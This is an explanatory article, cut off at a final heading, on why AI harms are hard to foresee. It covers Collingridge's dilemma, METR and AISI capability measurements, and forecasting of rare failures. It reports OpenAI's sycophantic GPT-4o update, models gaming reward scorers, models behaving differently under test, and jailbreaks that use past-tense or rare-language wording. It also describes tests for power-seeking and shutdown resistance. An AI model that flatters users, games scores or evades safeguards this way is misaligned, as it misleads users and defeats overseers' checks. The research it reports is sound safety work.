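# The speed of AI development and the difficulty of foreseeing harm before it occurs

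## What is the gap between releasing an AI system and knowing its effects?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach millions of people within days of its release, but learning its effects takes months or years. At release, the developer has test results but no record of how the system behaves with ordinary users, hostile users or other companies' software. Governments generally know less than the developer. The gap is widest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because their new abilities have no track record. The gap became a wide public concern in 2026, after AI agents carried out several hacking attacks.

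The difficulty is older than AI. Much of the discussion still draws on two ideas from the study of technology, David Collingridge's dilemma of control and Gary Marchant's pacing problem, which appeared about thirty years apart.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that to prevent a technology's harm, people must know that the harm exists or is coming and still be able to change the technology. He claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harm to justify restraining it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Writers often call the lack of early knowledge the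 information problem and the loss of later control the power problem.

Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design or use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were plain to everyone, but change had become hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument as a choice between two strategies that both fail. A society can try to predict consequences early, but the predictions are unreliable, or it can react to consequences as they unfold, but by then the technology has become hard to change.

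A young technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still unsettled. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on the dilemma, explains that effects become evident only as people turn a technology into products, spread it and tie it into social and economic life. Control becomes harder through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around the new one and must change if it does. Genus and Stirling add further obstacles from his work. Competing firms or states concentrate on winning the existing race and stop looking for alternatives to it. Experts whose sponsors favour a technology tend to be too optimistic about it. Large, capital-intensive systems with long lead times and special infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge studied this problem in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among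 other cases, and the data centres behind frontier models share most of these features.

Most earlier attempts to escape the dilemma tried to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people who decide about a new technology act in ignorance and should prepare to be wrong. He advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, so that they need not predict which harm will occur. By his definition, which Croy reproduces, a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. In practice, this favours small units over large ones, low fixed costs, continued monitoring and available alternatives.

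Croy found a flaw in Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable. Correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either, so the advice is least useful in the early period, when Collingridge most wanted people to follow it. Croy therefore gave up the claim of near-total ignorance. An electric car in 1990 was new in some ways, but forecasters could say much more about its consequences than anyone could have said about those of the car in 1908. He argued that many technologies lie in a middle range where prediction works to some degree. Frontier models probably do too. A developer can expect a new model to share many of its predecessor's faults, but cannot tell in advance which of those expectations will prove wrong.

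How easily a model can be corrected depends a good deal on how it is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or switch it off for everyone. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it cannot recall the copies. Correcting or withdrawing a hosted model can still be expensive, even without a technical obstacle, because customers build their work around it and could switch to a competitor.

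### The pacing problem

Marchant, a law scholar at Arizona State University, emphasized speed. He defined the pacing problem as the gap between the pace of science and technology and "the lagging responsiveness of legal and ...", a definition quoted in Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021). He attributed the gap to accelerating technology, but also to legislatures that were often deadlocked, agencies that were taking longer to write regulations and courts that moved slowly. According to his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), this leaves some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight.

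The introduction to the collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives privacy law as an example of law falling behind technology, because its regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is already changing. The US Clean Air Act had a similar fault. In 1990 Congress tied a graduated series of requirements to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

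The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem are easy to confuse. An essay on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with an implied preference for controlling technologies early in their development. Collingridge himself did not hold that preference, though some of his followers may. He distrusted early forecasts and wanted decisions that people could reverse.

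Merging the two problems also loses a useful distinction. Collingridge's dilemma is about knowledge and control over the life of a technology. Even a government that could pass a law overnight would face this dilemma, because it would still not know what to forbid. Marchant's problem is about relative speed, and it can arise when everybody understands the harm but the legislature is slow. Fast development makes both problems worse, since it leaves less time to learn about a technology before it becomes entrenched and puts the technology further ahead of the law.

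### From training to release, and after

A frontier model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the parameters after each error. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand. They can forecast fairly well how good the network will become at predicting text, but they are much less able to forecast which skills it will gain, so they have to look for those skills afterwards.

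Further training turns the network into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor). In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the model is adjusted to strengthen whatever earned a high score. This can produce habits that nobody intended, such as a trick that earns a high score from a scoring program without doing the work.

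Developers then test the model before release, in what are called pre-deployment evaluations. Some also invite outside testers such as METR, a non-profit organisation that measines what AI systems can do on their own. The results depend partly on the software around the model. When METR (2026) compared its old testing framework with a new one on the same tasks, two of five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. A model can therefore perform worse in a test than it will when someone runs it with better software.

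Many developers use a model inside the company before they release it to the public. This internal deployment can last for months and involves real code and sometimes access to company systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose results METR published on 5 November 2026. METR found that much of the speed-up in Anthropic's research came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and should be treated with caution, but the models were already changing how the company worked while almost nobody outside it could study them.

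A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will most likely not appear in a test of ten thousand, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Users also bring purposes, languages and combinations of tools that the testers did not think of. The developer keeps changing the product after release, too. It may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, or give it a longer memory or a new tool, and any of these changes can make earlier findings out of date even though the product keeps its name.

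### Three speeds

Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how fast capability changes, how fast evidence of harm accumulates and how fast rules change. These speeds have to be considered separately because a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the others. For example, a model can become much more capable without doing more harm, and harm can spread even when capability stays the same.

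How soon evidence of harm appears depends first on latency, the time between exposure to a system and visible harm. An agent that deletes a customer's database does visible damage within minutes. If heavy use of a chatbot weakened students' reasoning, researchers might need years of comparison to establish it, and by then the students would have moved through several later models. The quality of the evidence also depends on who gathers it, because more time does not by itself bring better knowledge where a few experts dominate a subject. Genus and Stirling recall that Collingridge's field called this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

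Rules change through statutes, regulations and court decisions, and through company policies, which managers can rewrite in weeks. Lawmakers face an evidence dilemma because acting early may waste effort on the wrong measures, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

### How fast capability changes

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, chiefly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

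P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b sets how sharply success falls as tasks grow longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time. The human benchmark is someone with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire.

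In January 2026 METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. The last column below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models included | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
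| From 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

These figures are less certain than they look. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between two versions of METR's test, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The new version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them; the rest were estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

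METR's scale is also open to doubt because it treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the improvement from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was within that easier range, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may overstate their progress. This objection applies less to the later rise from one hour to more than five.

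*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newer evidence and describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

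That unevenness supports part of the writer Ramez Naam's case against the chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than METR's tasks and models can complete only much shorter pieces of it. Naam reports that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would have predicted. This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a forecast of how soon AI will replace researchers. The data are less reassuring about harm, because some dangerous work, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, is more like METR's tidy tasks than like ordinary office work.

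### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures progress differently, by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and the index's scores shift slightly as new results come in.

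Growth on the public index has been fast but fairly steady since 2024. Anthropic's own version of the index shows steeper growth. METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Some of that acceleration may come from models that a public index cannot yet include.

Epoch AI also counted how often the lead on its index changed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest run after GPT-4, at just over three months. Not every change marks a clear advance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from o1 with a score of 144.6 to o1's 142.7, and their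 uncertainty ranges overlap. Gemini then led for 16 days before o3 passed it.

Seven weeks is a short time for research into an AI system's effects. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in August 2026 its public tracker still had no figure for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. A researcher who begins a long study of the leading model will usually publish it after another model has taken the lead. The study keeps much of its value because people still use older models and related models share faults, but readers have to judge how far the findings apply to a successor with a shorter record.

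## Why do developers miss failures in their own systems?

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Others are common in ordinary use, but the developer's tests do not measure them, or staff notice that something is wrong and release the model anyway. Running more of the same tests helps only with the rare failures.

### Rare failures and large numbers

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations include at least one case is:

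P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each conversation has probability p of producing a failure, all n conversations in a test avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the test produces it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of producing it. A billion conversations would produce about 1,000 cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at one conversation per user per week it would reach a billion conversations in two weeks.

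A run of tests without failures is also weaker evidence than it appears. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to find the highest failure rate consistent with such a result at 95% confidence. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when p is small. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, or some 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

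The arithmetic holds only if the developer recognises every failure. If a grading program misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The test conversations must also be a fair sample of real ones, which they seldom are. Developers can try to extrapolate the rate of rare failures from more common ones, but an unrepresentative sample makes that estimate unreliable too.

### Users and settings that the tests leave out

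The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

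Small differences in wording can cause a failure. Bengio and colleagues report that people have got past a model's safety training by writing a harmful request in the past tense or in a language uncommon in the training data. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

Developers also give too little thought to hostile users. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually just the template text that asks for it. The researchers sorted the risks in the remaining cards into categories and compared them with risks in the academic literature and with harms in the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports.

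| Kind of risk | Share of risks named by developers | Share of risks named by researchers | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the risks developers named concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or technical limitations (37%), and these two categories made up about half of the recorded harms. Their concerns were reasonable but left out fraud and scams, which accounted for 15% of recorded harms. Rao and colleagues think misuse is hard to foresee because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. A developer's warning that a model "outputs realistic faces" describes an ability that scammers could use in many ways, but it does not help anyone prevent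 a particular scam.

The comparison is limited because newspapers report a deepfake scam more readily than a slow change in working life, which may explain part of the gap between researchers' concerns and recorded harms. The model cards come from individuals as well as large companies, and they include only what developers had published by July 2024. Frontier companies may know more than they put in them.

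### Abilities that arrive early

Developers and governments choose tests and safeguards based on the abilities they expect the next model to have. If an ability appears earlier than expected, the tests may be too easy to measure it and the safeguards may not be ready.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had to raise its estimate of how fast models' hacking skills were improving. Like METR, it estimates time horizons, but for cybersecurity tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, which raises growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded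 both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tests also could not measure how far ahead of the trend the two newer models were. The longest task took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The February estimate of 4.7 months did not depend on any one earlier model, since leaving one out gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the trend still failed to predict the performance of the two newer models.

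AISI also runs longer simulations of attacks on small company networks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulation. A newer version then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. So an evaluation of an early version can be out of date before the model is generally released. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show how it would do against a well-defended company.

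### Harms that build up over time or across many users

A test that lasts a few minutes cannot show what months of use will do to a person. Even after release, the evidence is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers struggle to distinguish a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people think or decide, particularly in children who are still forming habits.

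Harm can also come from the combined effect of many outputs, none of which looks wrong by itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, threatening their income. A tester checking search results one at a time could have found each one acceptable. Reliance on a few models creates a similar problem, since one fault can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. Using several models gives less protection than it seems to, because separately developed models may share weaknesses.

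Companies have less reason to look for harms to society than for ordinary malfunctions. In the United States, companies that file with the securities regulator must disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the responsible companies made before and after each one. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. The share of system failures that filings left out fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, that share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

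These figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may foresee a harm but leave it out because it does not expect to pay for it. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern in roughly this way. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, while damage to the public at large rarely gives anyone a claim. The data also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

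### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-documented misses involved a common fault that several people had partly noticed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

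The fault came from training. OpenAI develops many small changes separately, tests each one and then combines them into a single model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

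A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each reply for quality and for user approval, and that w is the weight on approval:

Total score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
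| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training strengthens whichever reply scores higher. Suppose two changes each add ten percentage points to the weight that approval has in the score, and a flattering reply outscores a candid one only when both changes are in place. A developer who tests each change separately will miss that together they train the model to flatter.

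OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. The results of offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

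A larger sample would not have helped, because the fault was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the full release. More users in the A/B test would only have confirmed that people liked the model. Thumbs-up ratings were also used both as a reward in training and as one of the measures of success in the test, so a model that had learned to please its raters would tend to do well in both.

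OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, despite a vague doubt about it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its rules had made that decision likely. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while the company used its measures of problems such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI prepared for attackers and paid less attention to what an agreeable chatbot might do to an ordinary user, which is nearly the opposite of the blind spot in the Hugging Face model cards. Competition may encourage such decisions, because a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions that pressure.

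The testers' warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have some doubt about nearly every model, blocking a release whenever someone feels uneasy would stop nearly all releases. OpenAI could instead have asked the testers what felt wrong and written a test for it, which might have taken only a few days.

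By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a short explanation that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, which describes its explanation of the training fault as an early assessment.

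It is unclear how much harm the update did. The essay *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made this pattern much worse but did not start it. Its author did not know how often such cases occur. Restoring the old version therefore removed the sudden increase but probably not the whole problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the case in July, after the update had been withdrawn and the journalist Kashmir Hill had written about chatbot users whose conversations sent them "spiraling".

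OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

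The new tests should make this fault easier to catch, but giving more weight to human judgement is more useful against the next one, because nobody will have written a test for it. OpenAI accepted that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use would keep revealing subtle problems.

### Does structured foresight help?

A formal exercise might have led OpenAI to test for sycophancy, which it had already discussed. In an impact assessment, a team works through a set of questions about whom a system could harm and how. In scenario writing, people write short accounts of life with the system and look for problems in them. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), which develops a scenario-writing method, notes that researchers want ordinary people to take part as well, because experts dominate most assessments.

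The philosopher Seth Lazar defends this kind of work in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He thinks it is most needed where progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some influence over them. He believes AI meets all four conditions, though he concedes that people dispute how quickly its discoveries reach the public. A new model can reach billions of people through a software update, but many businesses take years to change how they work.

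Lazar agrees that nobody can forecast the overall effect of a technology. He thinks earlier writers were mistaken to predict that the internet would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles", or that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself, because they considered only the technology and ignored the society around it. He proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, an analyst assumes that a plausible extension of today's systems arrives and asks which features would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, if capable AI agents enter an economy that a few large platforms already dominate, they will probably concentrate power further. People can design against that hazard without knowing when the agents will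 arrive or how everything else will turn out.

Critics object that such speculation feeds hype, because it starts by accepting companies' claims about their products, and that it draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Lazar replies that a conditional projection cannot plausibly add to hype. That seems too confident, because headline writers can easily drop the "if". On the second objection, he says that whether concern for one problem reduces concern for another is an empirical question that nobody can settle by assertion. He is right, but that also means he can't reject the objection as firmly as he does.

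The objection has more force inside a company, where staff and time before a release are limited. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and formal than the one for dangers it already tracked, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This shows that a company can prepare carefully for severe future harms and still neglect an everyday one, though it doesn't prove that work on catastrophic risks took anything away from work on sycophancy.

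Analysts can also put the horizon in the wrong place. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, and many thought true command of language would require human-level AI. An analyst who set the horizon by those beliefs would have left out the chatbots that became popular soon afterwards. Lazar suspects that even AI able to transform every part of society lies within the horizon, because he expects it to resemble present systems and come from the same companies. If AISI's short experience with trend lines is typical, analysts should consider abilities some way beyond the current trend.

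### Evidence on foresight exercises

Lazar cites the response to discrimination by automated decision systems as a success. Researchers warned early that such systems would be biased, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems. He thinks this is why the harm has been smaller than the literature suggested. The explanation is plausible, but he offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of slow adoption or exaggerated early estimates.

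Studies of foresight tools mostly use easier measures than whether developers find real harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes an experiment with a tool that shows developers news reports of past AI incidents and helps them imagine who might suffer from their own product. Participants listed about four more harms with the tool than with a standard written guide, but the harms they listed with the tool were no more likely or severe on average. A longer list may still be useful if one of the extra harms turns out to matter, but the experiment did not follow the products to find out.

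*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that helps developers use past incidents by matching them to new products. It compares features such as the technology, the setting and the intended users, then ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by relevance. A language model preferred its recommendations to those of a generic system 86.2% of the time. Another language model, GPT-4o, had supplied the relevance scores that the ranking system learned from. The researchers checked a sample of the judgements against human opinion, and in a study with 21 people they found that people using the system considered more kinds of risk. These results do not show that the recommended incidents resembled the harm that a product later caused.

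Comparing company filings with later incidents gives some evidence of foresight, because the filings existed before the harm. A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck, so Allmendinger and colleagues reshuffled the risk types among each company's incidents and counted the matches again to see how many chance would produce. Companies had warned of 62% of system failures, slightly more than the 54% expected by chance, but of only 1% of social system harms, compared with 29% expected by chance. However, filings are legal documents, and companies don't write them to foresee every harm to the public.

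Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, object to judging foresight by whether its predictions come true, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it makes its own prediction false. They define anticipation as foresight combined with action, and they would judge a team by how it looked for harms, what it wrote down and what it did about them. By this definition, OpenAI had some foresight about sycophancy but did not anticipate it, because nobody turned the concern into a check that could delay the release.

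Their objection is sound, but researchers cannot tell from a record of careful work alone whether a team prevented a harm or the harm was never going to happen. To tell the difference, they could collect written forecasts before many releases, record which forecasts the developers acted on, and compare the harms that followed. Retrospective studies cannot easily replace this work. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) explains that impact assessments depend on observations of long and complicated processes, which makes it difficult to establish causes.

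## Can tests before release predict how a model will fail in use?

Developers can now estimate before release how often a chatbot will fail in common, familiar ways. These estimates are typically within a factor of two of the actual rate, though a few are off by a factor of ten or more. Forecasts of rare failures are much less accurate. No method yet predicts failures that depend on tools or abilities the previous model did not have.

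Most safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, or how it answers a set of difficult prompts. They are not meant to forecast failures, and neither result shows how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model can find the right letter through shortcuts that would not help it with a real problem. Tests also leave out many of the users and settings that a model encounters after release. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test because a full test would require the model to do part of the dangerous work, such as a step in making a weapon.

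Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to use tests to make numerical forecasts, so that the tests can be judged against later data.

### Extrapolating from a small test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability shows how close the model came to failing, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it failed.

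As people send more queries, it becomes more likely that one of them has an unusually high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that this maximum tends to grow in a regular way. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, then for large n:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that shows the largest values of many different random quantities follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern,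 which is close to a straight line on this scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability, −ln p, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A user who found the worst of the 100,000 could expect a harmful answer after repeating it a few dozen times, even though the developer's test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

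The main experiments used requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. To save computing, most experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, and not of every answer that would have helped.

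The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method assumes the scores follow a normal distribution and fits it to all the queries in the test.

| Forecast | Average miss, line through the ten highest scores | Average miss, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50 times | about 250 times |
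| Share of queries above a set danger level | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | about 20 times | about 320 times |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these errors involve tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method also erred mostly in the safer direction, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

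Jones and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the text. The method correctly predicted three times out of four whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested models for power-seeking, resistance to shutdown and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere. The tests used multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, and 100,000 different standing instructions that each set the model up as some kind of assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made that answer the likelier choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when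 it acts freely.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues believe that reaching billions would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on the logarithmic plot, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the line is fitted to ten points. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The method can therefore estimate the effect of greater scale if the developer already has questions like the ones people will ask.

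### Replaying real conversations

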